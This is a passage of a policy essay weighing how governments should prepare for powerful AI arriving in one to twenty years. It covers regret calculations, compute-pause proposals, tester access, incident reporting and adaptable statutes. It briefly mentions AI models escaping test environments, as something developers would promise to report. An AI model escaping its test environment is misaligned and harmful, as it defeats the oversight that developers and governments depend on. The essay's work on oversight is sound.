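In decision theory, regret also includes what the government could have gained by choosing something else. If the arrival date were one year away, a government that built reporting systems instead of restricting AI would have 28 points of regret. A government that restricted AI would have none, but its regret would be 10 points if arrival were five years away and almost 39 if it were 20. Spending money on the groundwork would cause little regret at any arrival date, but doing nothing more could cause a lot.

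Someone unsure about the date has to weigh these outcomes by their probabilities. Someone who expects arrival in either one year or five should restrict now if they give one year more than about a 27% chance. If they also give a 25% chance to arrival in 20 years, the threshold rises to about 45%, because a long and unnecessary restriction is so expensive. Most published forecasts give arrival within a year a much lower probability than that.

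A government can avoid most of the regret if AI arrives in one year by combining the groundwork with a power to stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because they fear that a government could abuse them, which they think is already happening in the Defense Department's contract dispute with Anthropic. Their fear is reasonable, but leaving out these powers makes their plan weakest if AI arrives early. A short order that the government must defend in court, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, looks better than having no power at all.

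Even people who want restrictions soon would benefit from some groundwork. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers, leaving none for improving their models. The government would need to know little more than how each company uses its chips. A more flexible version would reserve perhaps 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research, with auditors inside the companies to check. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, so auditors would have to recognise such research. The most ambitious would set a maximum level of risk for each company, and independent assessors would have to estimate each company's risk. Each step up allows more useful work to continue but needs better information and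 more skilled staff.

### What to build first

If powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, governments should start with what they can do without a new law. Hiring staff comes first, because reports and access are little use to an office where nobody understands them. Private salaries can be many times what a government pays, so a bigger budget may not fill the jobs quickly. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of experts from private companies who would advise the government in an emergency. These experts would need security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules before the emergency began.

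Governments could negotiate access to unreleased models at the same time. The agreements should specify which versions testers will get, whether safeguards will be turned off, and how soon a company must respond when testers find something dangerous. An incident channel could begin as a telephone number, a short form and a promise from each leading developer to report any model that escapes a test environment. Officials would also need a written plan for who decides how to respond to a call. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* similarly finds that detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

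If arrival is 20 years away, the order is almost reversed. Most of today's testers will have changed jobs, and the companies that signed the agreements may no longer lead the field. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, so rules tailored to today's companies and methods may not suit even 2035. A statute is more likely to last, particularly one that gives an office a permanent duty to collect information and publish some of it. Standard identifiers for models and incidents also belong near the start, since they are cheap and officials cannot easily add them to old records.

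The statute needs a way to change. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators allow for both updating a threshold's number and replacing what it measures. Winter and Bullock show how quickly a fixed number can fail. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold, and within months of its veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count as frontier models, which is safer if the law makes it easier to add models than to remove them.

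If AI is 20 years away, training people who are still at school also makes sense. Ord lists doctorates, new research fields and teaching among the projects that can be extremely valuable if AI arrives late, though they would do almost nothing to help a government if AI arrived next year.

Most governments do not know which case they are in, so they should start quick and slow projects together. They can hire testers without waiting for a statute, and legislators can draft one while an agency negotiates access. Quick and slow projects compete mainly for political attention. If Congress is likely to pass only one AI law in the next few years, that law should prioritize incident reports, access for testers and a limited power to stop a dangerous model over longer safety documents, because the biggest companies already publish those and the states already require them.
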